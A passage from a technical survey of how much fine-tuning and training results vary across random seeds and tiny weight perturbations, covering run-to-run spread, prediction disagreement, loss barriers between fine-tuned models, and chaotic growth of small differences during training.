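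Fine-tuned language models also seem to fall short of calibration. In the RoBERTa-large runs of Zhou and colleagues, the error rate on QNLI was 5.5%, but two runs disagreed on only 3.2% of the questions. The runs shared many of their mistakes, perhaps because they all began from the same pretrained weights. For such models, the calibration formula overstates the noise. For RTE, at the 67% accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' repaired recipe, the formula gives 2.4 points of noise, and the measured spread was 2.7 points. The true noise is probably less than 2.4 points, but it could still explain much of the spread that remained after their repairs.

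### Where the differences between runs are real

Jordan's result concerns networks trained to convergence and tested on data like their training data. Outside those conditions, the distribution-wise variance can be large.

After only 4 passes over CIFAR-10, the spread was 0.56 points, while independent errors would give 0.22. The estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.52, so almost all the variation was real. This may not carry over to fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning often lasts only three passes, because the number of passes may not be the deciding factor. In a follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), Jordan used a much faster training method that took at most 20 passes. In every case, the distribution-wise variance was at least five times smaller than the test-set variance. Jordan concluded that distribution-wise variance depends more on how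 quickly training converges than on how long it lasts.

An overly high learning rate has a similar effect. When Jordan doubled the best rate for the 64-pass runs, the spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance grew fivefold. The measured spread can therefore change little even when the real differences between models change a lot.

The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from Jordan, who fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, with three passes over the training data per run. Jordan then applied the same estimate to the 1,725 test examples.

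| Model | Spread on the test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

BERT-base behaves like the converged image networks. The 15% of its seeds that scored best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-large has about 100 times as much distribution-wise variance as BERT-base, and its scores on the two sets are clearly correlated. Its test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points, which Jordan attributes to the instability that Mosbach and colleagues had studied. A run that fails to learn the task will do badly on any test set, so failed runs count as real variance.

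Dodge and colleagues got large gains by fine-tuning BERT-large many times and keeping the best run, and Jordan's figures support that strategy for this model. For BERT-base, the same strategy mostly selects the run that happened to suit the validation set. The gain from keeping the best of many seeds therefore depends on how much the runs really differ in quality, and when the recipe is unstable, much of that gain probably comes from discarding failed runs. Once a fix has removed the failures, trying more seeds helps less, and the best run's validation score will exaggerate how good it is.

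Shifted test data are the most important exception for deployed models, whose inputs rarely match the fine-tuning set. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested them on its validation set and four other sets. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on the validation set and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. It was about 0.18 on both a set of artistic renditions and a set of objects in unusual settings, and 0.257 on a set of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs will on average differ by more than a point in true accuracy on sketches. No run was generally superior, since accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on objects in unusual settings.

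Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger effect in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter speech model on read-aloud English audiobooks, using six seeds that all started from identical weights. On held-out audiobooks, the word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words the model gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a set of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score did worst. This is a case of underspecification, in which models that fit the training data equally well behave differently on other data.

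Ginjala and colleagues also tested whether a small test set caused the spread. They measured the ratio of the error rate for the worst-served accent to that for the best-served, first on 2,333 recordings and then on 8,998. The larger set made the sampling uncertainty in this ratio nine times smaller, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.22, because more test data can't remove differences between the models themselves. The ratio mostly tracks overall accuracy, though, so this result is better evidence about how well the models transcribe than about how fairly they treat accents.

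Accuracy can also be steady while another property varies. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated Jordan's split test on certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that no small change to the input alters the model's answer. They trained ten small networks from scratch on handwritten digits. Accuracy had a spread of 0.06 points, partly because they stopped each run when it reached 99.4%, but certified robustness had a spread of up to 29 points. On the digits, seeds that did well on one half of the test inputs also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, though this figure is very uncertain with only ten networks and 50 inputs per half.

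### Checking fine-tuned language models

Jordan's estimate requires every run's answer to every question, which papers rarely publish. For yes-or-no tasks, the average rate at which two runs disagree, d, is enough. If a run gets example i wrong with probability εᵢ, two runs disagree on it with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). When errors are independent across examples, the variance in accuracy on n examples is therefore d/(2n). This formula doesn't assume calibration. The table applies it to the five RoBERTa-large runs of Zhou and colleagues, with spreads in points.

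| Task | Examples scored | Disagreement | Spread expected from independent errors | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MRPC | 408 | 7.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| BoolQ | 1,886 | 5.2% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 277 | 7.2% | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| WiC | 1,200 | 20.9% | 0.93 | 2.83 |
| COPA | 100 | 32.4% | 4.0 | 12.8 |
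| MultiRC | 4,848 | 23.8% | 0.5 | 12.2 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 500 | 28.2% | 1.7 | 18.2 |

A standard deviation from five runs can easily be off by a third, so the measured spread is informative only when it is far from what noise would produce. On the first five tasks, there is no sign that any run was better than another. For SST-2, the evidence is unclear. On the last four, the measured spread is 3 to 24 times what independent errors would produce, so the models must really differ. In the most extreme cases, this is probably because some runs failed. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the runs differed in how readily they answered yes, and the share of true matches they found had a spread of 8 points.

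If even the disagreement is unknown, the average accuracy p and the number of test questions n still allow a cruder check, because independent errors can't produce a variance above p(1 − p)/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a large language model with LoRA to reason in Greek and scored it on 1,000 questions. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while independent errors would produce at most about 1.4. The lowest-scoring run also left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so it had partly failed. Three runs are too few to say how often that happens.

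Pretraining loss is different again, because it averages a continuous quantity over a lot of text. For a model with 50 million parameters, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027 and attributes only about 5% of the variance to the finite validation set, so nearly all of this small spread reflects real differences between the trained models.

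### Steady averages and changing answers

When many answers change but average accuracy barely moves, the gains and losses have mostly cancelled, and they cancel more completely on a larger test set. On QQP, two of the RoBERTa runs disagree on 4% of 40,430 questions, or about 1,600. In each disagreement, one run is right and the other is wrong. If which run is right is random, their numbers of correct answers will typically differ by about the square root of 1,600, which is 40 questions or 0.1 percentage points. A test set four times as large would halve the typical difference in percentage points but leave the disagreement at 4%.

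Gains and losses in correct answers also cancel out between a model and its fine-tuned version. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on 256 medical exam questions and then tested on four other subjects. On average, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes flips and proposes counting them whenever someone compresses a model. Unlike prediction disagreement, flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

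Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, study language models that classify rows of a table, such as credit applications. Besides average pairwise disagreement, they measure arbitrariness, the share of cases on which similarly accurate models do not all agree. Adding models can never lower this share. In the example with 77 coin-flip questions, two runs disagree on 14% of the test set on average, but ten runs will produce both answers on nearly all 77 questions, which make up 28% of the test set. Hamman and colleagues also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are stable, since a new seed can reverse even confident predictions.

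A bank that has to justify refusing a loan needs to know how often models from different runs disagree, or preferably whether this particular applicant's result changes with the seed. Average accuracy doesn't show that, however large the test set is. An engineer deciding whether to train twenty models and keep one needs the distribution-wise variance, measured on data like those the model will be used on. The ordinary run-to-run spread shows how far the score might move if someone repeated the training recipe and evaluated the result on the same test set.

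## Does a tiny change to the starting weights lead to a different model?

When training starts from random weights, the smallest change a computer can make to one weight alters about as many predictions as a new seed would. Fine-tuning from pretrained weights is much less sensitive to small changes. Copies of a pretrained image classifier that differ slightly at the start of fine-tuning usually finish in the same basin, though with different weights. Some fine-tuned language models, however, finish in separate basins. Researchers have measured the effect on scores far less often.

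### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested which source of randomness in training matters most. They trained a 14-layer ResNet from random weights on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes over the data. They varied one source at a time and trained 100 networks for each. The sources were the initial weights, the data order, the random cropping and flipping of images, and rounding differences in cuDNN, a software library that runs neural networks on graphics processors. They then held all of these constant and changed a single weight by one bit.

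| What varied | Spread in accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

A one-bit change moves a weight to the next number the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of networks that differed only in this way, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to 0.12 points, with the networks at 90.0% and 90.12%.

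This result explains why the rows of the table are so similar. Any source of randomness that changes the weights, however slightly, causes at least as much divergence as the one-bit change. Combining sources adds little variation, because one source is enough to produce nearly all of it.

The one-bit change produces different models, but there is no sign that some are better than others. With 10,000 test images and 90% accuracy, independent errors could produce a spread of up to 0.3 points, and the measured spread was 0.21. The networks differ in which images they get wrong. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two networks whose starting weights differed by one bit, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, the same gain as from averaging two networks that differed in every source of randomness.

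The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on newspaper text, where two runs disagreed on 17.7% of next-word predictions after a one-bit change and 17.4% when everything varied. On ImageNet, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task on which the networks were 99% accurate. Disagreement was 0.30% after the one-bit change and 0.56% when everything varied.

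After a one-bit change to its starting weights, a linear classifier's weights stayed extremely close to those of the original throughout training, and none of its test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer restored the sensitivity, with a spread of 0.28 points.

Jordan repeated the test with a slightly larger change, multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 passes over CIFAR-10, the altered and original networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. But after short training, the altered weight caused disagreement of 7.0–7.5%, less than the roughly 8.5% from new seeds. Since fine-tuning is usually short, a tiny change to the weights may also have less effect on it than a new seed would.

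### Perturb one copy and train both

Kwok and colleagues extended these tests by perturbing one of two identical copies of a network and training both under the same conditions. They started from random or pretrained weights, and varied the size of the perturbation, σ, and the training step at which they applied it.

σ is the size of the perturbation relative to the network's random initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a perturbation 1% as large as those weights. Without a perturbation, the two copies end up identical.

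Their main measure of how far the copies diverge is the loss barrier. If L is the loss on the training data, and ω and ω′ are the final weights of the two copies, the barrier is

max over α between 0 and 1 of [ L(αω + (1 − α)ω′) − αL(ω) − (1 − α)L(ω′) ]

The first term is the loss of a blended network, in which each weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two copies. The other two terms subtract the same weighted average of the two copies' losses.

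Suppose that the two copies have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and that the loss peaks halfway between them at 0.45. The average of the copies' losses is 0.11, so the barrier is 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right answer is about 90% for the copies and 64% for the blend. If the barrier is zero, the copies share a basin. Kwok and colleagues compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced points, including the two ends, so they could miss a very narrow peak.

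A barrier describes the networks made by blending two models' weights. The two models themselves can be equally accurate however high the barrier is. A high barrier matters directly to people who merge models by averaging their weights, because the merged model will be poor. For everyone else, it is evidence that the two runs found different solutions.

### Sensitivity fades early in training

Kwok and colleagues first tested ResNet-20s, trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps in the standard setup. A perturbation of σ = 0.0001 at the start of training produced a large barrier by the end. They then applied this perturbation to fewer and fewer weights. Perturbing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

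This extreme sensitivity faded quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, or about 125 steps in, while the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through training, only a perturbation of σ = 0.1, a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

The direction of the perturbation also began to matter as training progressed. At the start, random Gaussian noise and the gradient of a fresh batch both led to high barriers. Later, Gaussian noise had less effect than a batch perturbation of the same size. A test that uses only random noise could therefore overstate how robust a partly trained network is to ordinary training noise.

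These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the randomness vary. The final spread in accuracy was almost as large as when the randomness varied from the start. But their randomness continued for the rest of training, while a perturbation happens once. They also measured accuracy, and networks in the same basin can still get different images wrong. A network can therefore settle into a basin early while many of its predictions can still change.

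A barrier could also arise merely because training had reordered the units in one copy. Kwok and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink.

The algorithm doesn't always find the best ordering, so its complete failure here isn't proof. But the failure is stronger evidence because the algorithm did lower barriers between networks with different initial weights in earlier work. The networks' internal activity also became less similar as the barriers grew. Together, these results suggest that the copies had learned different functions.

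A longer warm-up made the networks more robust, as did a wider network with fewer layers, while Adam made them less robust. Even combining the two helpful settings did not remove the barriers that followed a perturbation at the start of training. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Its main text and a conference poster by Kwok and colleagues report that larger batches help and weight decay hurts, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

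The perturbations had little effect on average accuracy. In every training setup, the perturbed networks averaged between 88% and 90% on the test images, with a standard deviation of at most about one percentage point across all perturbation sizes and times. Kwok and colleagues found no correlation between a network's barrier and its test accuracy.

### Perturbing a pretrained model

Pretrained networks withstood perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those that made randomly initialised networks diverge. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. They also did the reverse. The table shows the results of perturbing the fully pretrained network after one step of fine-tuning.

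| Fine-tuning | Perturbation size σ | Final distance between the copies | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.00001 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

The distance between the two copies' final weights hardly depends on the size of the perturbation. A perturbation 1,000 times larger increased it by only 3–4%. Even the smallest perturbation led to clearly different weights, but the loss barely rose, if at all, between the two sets of weights. A difference in final weights is therefore almost guaranteed, and on its own is poor evidence that two fine-tuned models differ in any way that matters.

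Perturbing the network 10% of the way through fine-tuning, instead of at the start, reduced the distance by only a few percent. The barriers also stayed at 0.01 or below for these perturbation sizes when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint saved after only 30% of the 75,000 pretraining steps. But with a checkpoint from about 180 steps (0.24% of pretraining), the barriers looked more like those from ordinary training. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights had even larger barriers.

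Stability also depended on the pair of tasks. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, perhaps because learning 100 classes prepares a network better for ten than learning ten prepares it for 100.

More pretraining meant more stability for these small image networks, but not for the larger models they tested. They fine-tuned four vision transformers, with 86 million to 632 million parameters, on CIFAR-100. Vision transformers process images with the same kind of architecture as BERT. As before, earlier and larger perturbations led to higher barriers. The highest barriers came from the model that had received an extra round of training on ImageNet, and were about ten times those of a model of the same size without it.

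The language models gave a similar result. Kwok and colleagues took MultiBERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five GLUE tasks. The size of the perturbation mattered more than it had for the ResNets, and perturbations early in fine-tuning again did the most. On QNLI and RTE, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The same checkpoint also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning on all five tasks:

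| Task | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| RTE | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| MRPC | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| SST-2 | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| CoLA | 72% | 77% | 84% |

So the most easily diverted checkpoint can still be the best one to start from. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the longest-trained checkpoint was brittle because it had overfitted its pretraining text. They point out that before any fine-tuning it scored only 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE, below the two earlier checkpoints. This is weak support, because all three checkpoints had yet to learn either task and scored close to chance.

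They also tested OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints again had higher barriers.

The distance between two fine-tuned language models can be a poor predictor of the barrier between them. In the ResNets, barriers rose steadily with distance, but in BERT they had little or no relation to distance, depending on the task. OLMo behaved more like the ResNets. Differences in the order of the units didn't explain the barriers in BERT or the vision transformers, since the matching algorithm found no better order than the existing one.

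These experiments don't give a general threshold below which a perturbation is safe. The size needed to separate two copies varied with the model, the task, the amount of pretraining and when the perturbation was applied. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs.

### One basin or several

Before this work, many researchers expected all fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model to end in the same basin. The main evidence for this came from *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020), which fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet separately on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches.

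Blending the weights of two fine-tuned runs generally did not reduce accuracy, and some blends did slightly better than either run. Blending two networks trained from random weights clearly reduced accuracy, even when both had started from the same random weights. Fine-tuned runs also made more similar mistakes than runs trained from random weights.

On most of the tasks, fine-tuned runs were much closer together than runs from random weights. On clip art, for example, the distance was 178 between fine-tuned runs and 822 between runs from random weights. The X-rays were an exception, with distances of 200 and 255, but even there, only the runs from random weights had a barrier between them. As with BERT, distance alone doesn't determine whether two models share a basin.

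*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuned language models don't always share a basin of low loss. It compared 100 copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, 100 on QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 on CoLA. The copies for each task started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their random seeds.

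Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the loss barrier. It is the highest barrier found on any part of the line between two models. Suppose that two models both have a loss of 0.50, and that along the line between them the loss falls to 0.40, rises to 0.48, falls to 0.40 again and returns to 0.50. The loss barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, but the convexity gap is 0.08 because the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 between the two dips.

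On each task, the models fell into two groups, with small convexity gaps within each group and large gaps between the groups. The table compares average scores on ordinary validation data and on out-of-distribution tests. The CoLA scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100.

| Fine-tuning task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Validation accuracy | 84.4 | 83.9 |
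| MNLI | Word-overlap test accuracy | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | Validation F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | Scrambled-question F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Validation score | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA | Score on sentences from new sources | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The clearest difference is on MNLI. The word-overlap test contains pairs such as "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse", which use the same words but don't imply each other. The 12 models in the smaller group nearly always got such pairs wrong, as if ignoring word order. The larger group did better because it used sentence structure more, but it still got most of them wrong. On ordinary MNLI data, the two groups differed by only half a point.

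The link between basins and behaviour is weaker on the other tasks. On QQP, the groups differed by only 1.2 points on scrambled questions, and ordinary validation scores distinguished them more clearly. On CoLA, the smaller group was a single model out of 48. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, although the gaps between those models were about as large as in BERT. A barrier between two models therefore doesn't always mean they have learned different strategies.

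Longer fine-tuning probably would not have merged the groups. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group during training, but those near the centre of either group moved deeper into that group.

The new output layer seems partly responsible for separating the runs. Juneja and colleagues first trained this layer alone, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. The gaps became much smaller and the two groups largely disappeared. The output layer has a single best solution in the first stage, so all the runs begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Some of the apparent sensitivity in the pretrained weights may therefore come from the output layer's random starting values.

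Several things could explain why Neyshabur and colleagues found one basin and Juneja and colleagues found two. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can rely on local textures, while understanding a sentence requires a consistent reading of the whole, but they did not test this. The type of data is unlikely to be the only reason, since Kwok and colleagues found that extra training also raised barriers in vision transformers. The two studies also used different measures. Neyshabur and colleagues looked for drops in test performance, but loss can rise moderately without such a drop if the right answer remains the most likely one.

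The BERT models in these groups had different data orders, so their separation doesn't prove that one small change to the weights could move a model from one group to the other. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers in BERT that make this plausible, but they did not run the word-overlap test on their perturbed copies.

### How far a score might move

There is little direct evidence on whether slightly altering a checkpoint changes the final score after fine-tuning. Summers and Dinneen, and separately Jordan, measured how a tiny change affects predictions, but only in networks trained from random weights. Kwok and colleagues perturbed pretrained models, but they report barriers rather than changes in the fine-tuned models' scores.

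The closest measurement comes from the AQLoRA experiments, in which rounding differences alone produced about as much spread as new seeds. A tiny change to the starting weights would probably have an effect of similar size, since it would also start the runs slightly apart. It is unlikely to have a larger effect than a new seed, which changes the data order throughout training. If so, the run-to-run spread for a given recipe is a reasonable upper estimate of how far a tiny change would typically move the score. This estimate doesn't cover large changes, which can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

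## Why does a small difference grow during training?

The gap between two training runs widens while the loss surface under them curves downwards, as on a ridge, and closes once both runs are in the same valley. You can check this by hand with a "network" that has a single weight, x, and the loss

f(x) = (x² − 1)² / 4

This loss has two minima, at x = −1 and x = 1. The loss is zero at both, and a ridge separates them at x = 0. The gradient is x³ − x, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 replaces x at each step with

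x − 0.1(x³ − x) = 1.1x − 0.1x³

### Starting on a ridge and starting in a valley

Suppose one run starts at x = 0.000000001 and another at x = −0.000000001. While x is tiny, x³ is negligible, so each step multiplies both values, and therefore the gap between them, by 1.1. The runs are 0.00003 apart after 100 steps, 0.37 apart after 200 and 0.89 apart after 210. After 230 steps they are at 0.97 and −0.97, close to opposite minima. Their losses are equal at every step, so the divergence is not visible in the loss curves.

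If two runs start at 0.5 and 0.500000001, the gap between them grows by about 4% over the first three steps, because 0.5 is still on the rounded upper part of the ridge. The gap then shrinks, eventually by 20% a step. After 50 steps it is about 1/6,000 of its original size, and both runs are practically at x = 1.

Pretraining moves a network from random starting weights, which can easily lie on a ridge in the loss, into a valley. This probably explains much of why Kwok and colleagues needed far larger perturbations to separate copies of a pretrained network than copies of a randomly initialized one. But fine-tuning uses a different loss, and weights at the bottom of a valley in the pretraining loss may lie on a slope or even a ridge in the fine-tuning loss. The new output layer also starts from random values. Pretraining therefore protects against small differences only to the extent that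 the two losses have similar valleys.

### Which curvatures amplify a difference

In a real network the difference between two runs is a long list of numbers, δ, with one entry per weight. While δ is small, one step of plain gradient descent on the same batch changes it to

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) δₜ

Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures the curvature of the loss in every direction. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh.

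If h is negative, this factor is above 1 and the difference grows. If h is zero, the difference doesn't change. If h is between 0 and 2/η, the difference shrinks. If h is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the difference changes sign at every step and grows. The valley is then so steep that each step overshoots the floor and lands higher up the opposite wall.

In the one-weight example, h is 3x² − 1, which is −1 on the ridge and 2 at the minima, so the factors are 1.1 and 0.8. With a learning rate above 1, the limit 2/η falls below 2, and a run can no longer settle even at the minima. As the rate rises further, the weight first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and at a rate of about 1.6 it moves chaotically between the two valleys (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*).

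Curvature changes as training moves, so a single step says little about the long run. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the average growth over K steps:

Λ = (1/K) ln σ(J_{K−1} … J₁J₀)

Each J is the matrix I − ηH for one step, and σ is the largest factor by which their product can stretch a vector. If Λ is positive, nearby runs separate exponentially, and a difference of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps. On the ridge, Λ is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, so a difference of 10⁻⁹ takes about 217 steps to reach size one. For the runs that start near 0.5, Λ is −0.17 over the first 50 steps.

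Training on random batches complicates this because each batch has its own curvature, so a small difference along the same direction can grow at one step and shrink at the next. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem for this case. Runs that start close enough to a typical zero-loss minimum tend to stay near it if the long-run exponent there is negative, but not if it is positive. A negative exponent means that small differences shrink on average, even if they grow at some steps.

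### Do real networks behave this way?

In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022) tested the linear theory on networks small enough for the full Hessian to be calculated at every step. The networks learned to classify small images of handwritten digits or clothes, and most had one hidden layer of 20 units. Almost all the stretching directions had negative curvature, and curvatures above 2/η were rare.

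They then removed the stretching directions from every update, and the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Removing all the directions with positive curvature did far less harm. The one-weight example suggests a reason, since on the ridge the direction that separates the runs is also the only one that lowers the loss. Preventing updates in such directions would therefore also prevent much of the learning.

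The Lyapunov exponents were positive early in training and then fell towards zero, so nearby runs separated exponentially at first and slowly later. They kept moving apart after accuracy stopped improving. Herrmann and colleagues fitted the distance with √(αt² + βt), which combines a steady drift with a random walk. In the main experiment the distance reached about 1, while two networks with independent random weights would start about 6.4 apart.

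Kwok and colleagues looked for the same exponential growth in a larger image network, ResNet-20, but did not find it in either the distance between the copies or the loss barrier. During exponential growth, a perturbation 1,000 times larger should leave the copies 1,000 times further apart, but their curves for perturbations of very different sizes nearly coincided. One explanation is that a brief exponential phase had already ended and the distance had reached a ceiling, but Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open.

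A small difference can grow exponentially for a brief period during training. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) changed each weight of a small digit classifier by at most 10⁻⁸ and trained it on the whole data set at every step. With a learning rate of 10, the distance between the changed and unchanged networks nearly doubled at each step for about 30 steps, then levelled off. However, that rate is far higher than usual, and they saw no exponential growth at low rates.

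Liu and colleagues found even faster early growth in OLMo-1B, using a measure that combines differences in the weights and in the optimiser's next update. On this measure, a relative change of 10⁻⁶ in the weights grew at least 24,000-fold in three steps. Rounding may account for some of this growth, since the model did its calculations in a 16-bit format. After 200 steps, the two copies' updates differed by only 6–9% of an update's length, and the figure was much the same for initial changes 100 times larger.

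The effect of a small difference also depends on when it arises. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 from random weights and perturbed copies by 10⁻⁷ at various steps. In VGG-16, perturbations before about step 2,500 produced a high loss barrier and many changed predictions, but only after training had passed that step. Later perturbations had little effect. In ResNet-20, sensitivity fell between steps 100 and 500, which roughly agrees with the early drop that Kwok and colleagues saw.

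The study tracked how a training step on one image changes the network's output on others. Early in training, this pattern of influence changed rapidly and without much structure. In the second phase, the networks kept learning, but the pattern stayed within a narrow range. Pretraining should take a model past its most sensitive phase, although the study didn't test whether a new task can bring that phase back.

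High curvature alone is a poor guide to how fast runs will separate. Farid trained a one-block transformer on the full data set at every step and examined 26 runs in detail. At every step, between two and six directions had curvature above 2/η, which is high enough for that step to stretch a difference along them. But the steepest directions at successive steps were nearly perpendicular, so a difference that one step stretched didn't keep growing at the next. The largest growth factor was between 0.9998 and 1.019 per two steps, and even at 1.019 a difference takes about 74 steps to double.

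### Sensitive and stable checkpoints

The linear formula above is incomplete for models trained with Adam, because the training state also includes the running averages m and v. A difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes both averages, and the averages affect many later updates.

A difference can also begin in the averages, m and v. Liu and colleagues made a relative change of 10⁻⁵ to either the weights, m or v at ten checkpoints of their 77-million-parameter model, then trained the changed and original copies on the same batches for 200 steps. On average, the two copies' updates differed by 0.51 times the length of an update when the change was in the weights or m, and by 0.53 times when it was in v.

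These averages hide large differences between checkpoints. The table compares the most sensitive checkpoint with the most stable one.

| Effect of the perturbation | Sensitive checkpoint (step 2,000) | Stable checkpoint (step 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between updates after 200 steps, relative to their length | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Distance between weights after 1,000 steps, relative to their size | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
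| Disagreement on the first-choice token after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Benchmark answers unchanged after 1,000 steps | 87% | 99% |
| Generated passages unchanged after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

After 200 steps from the sensitive checkpoint, perturbing the weights had changed 35.7% of first-choice tokens, as described earlier, and 16.2% of the answers on three complete multiple-choice benchmarks. Only one of 128 generated passages stayed the same. Even so, perturbing the state never changed the average loss on held-out text by more than 0.06 nats.

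Liu and colleagues designed a score to find sensitive checkpoints in advance. It estimates how strongly a small random change to the weights would affect the next few updates. They note that it isn't a true Lyapunov exponent, because it measures only the growth in the last step of a short calculation. The score had a correlation of 0.64 with the difference between updates after 200 steps across the ten checkpoints.

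The learning rate predicted that difference much better, with a correlation of 0.98. This fits the linear theory, in which the learning rate multiplies the curvature. In their schedule, the rate at step 2,000 was about 3.7 times the rate at step 4,000, so much of the contrast in the table may reflect larger updates. The learning rate doesn't explain everything, though. With two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the response at step 3,500 was only about a quarter as large. When Liu and colleagues tested predictions across seeds, adding their score to simple measures such as the learning rate did not consistently improve the predictions.

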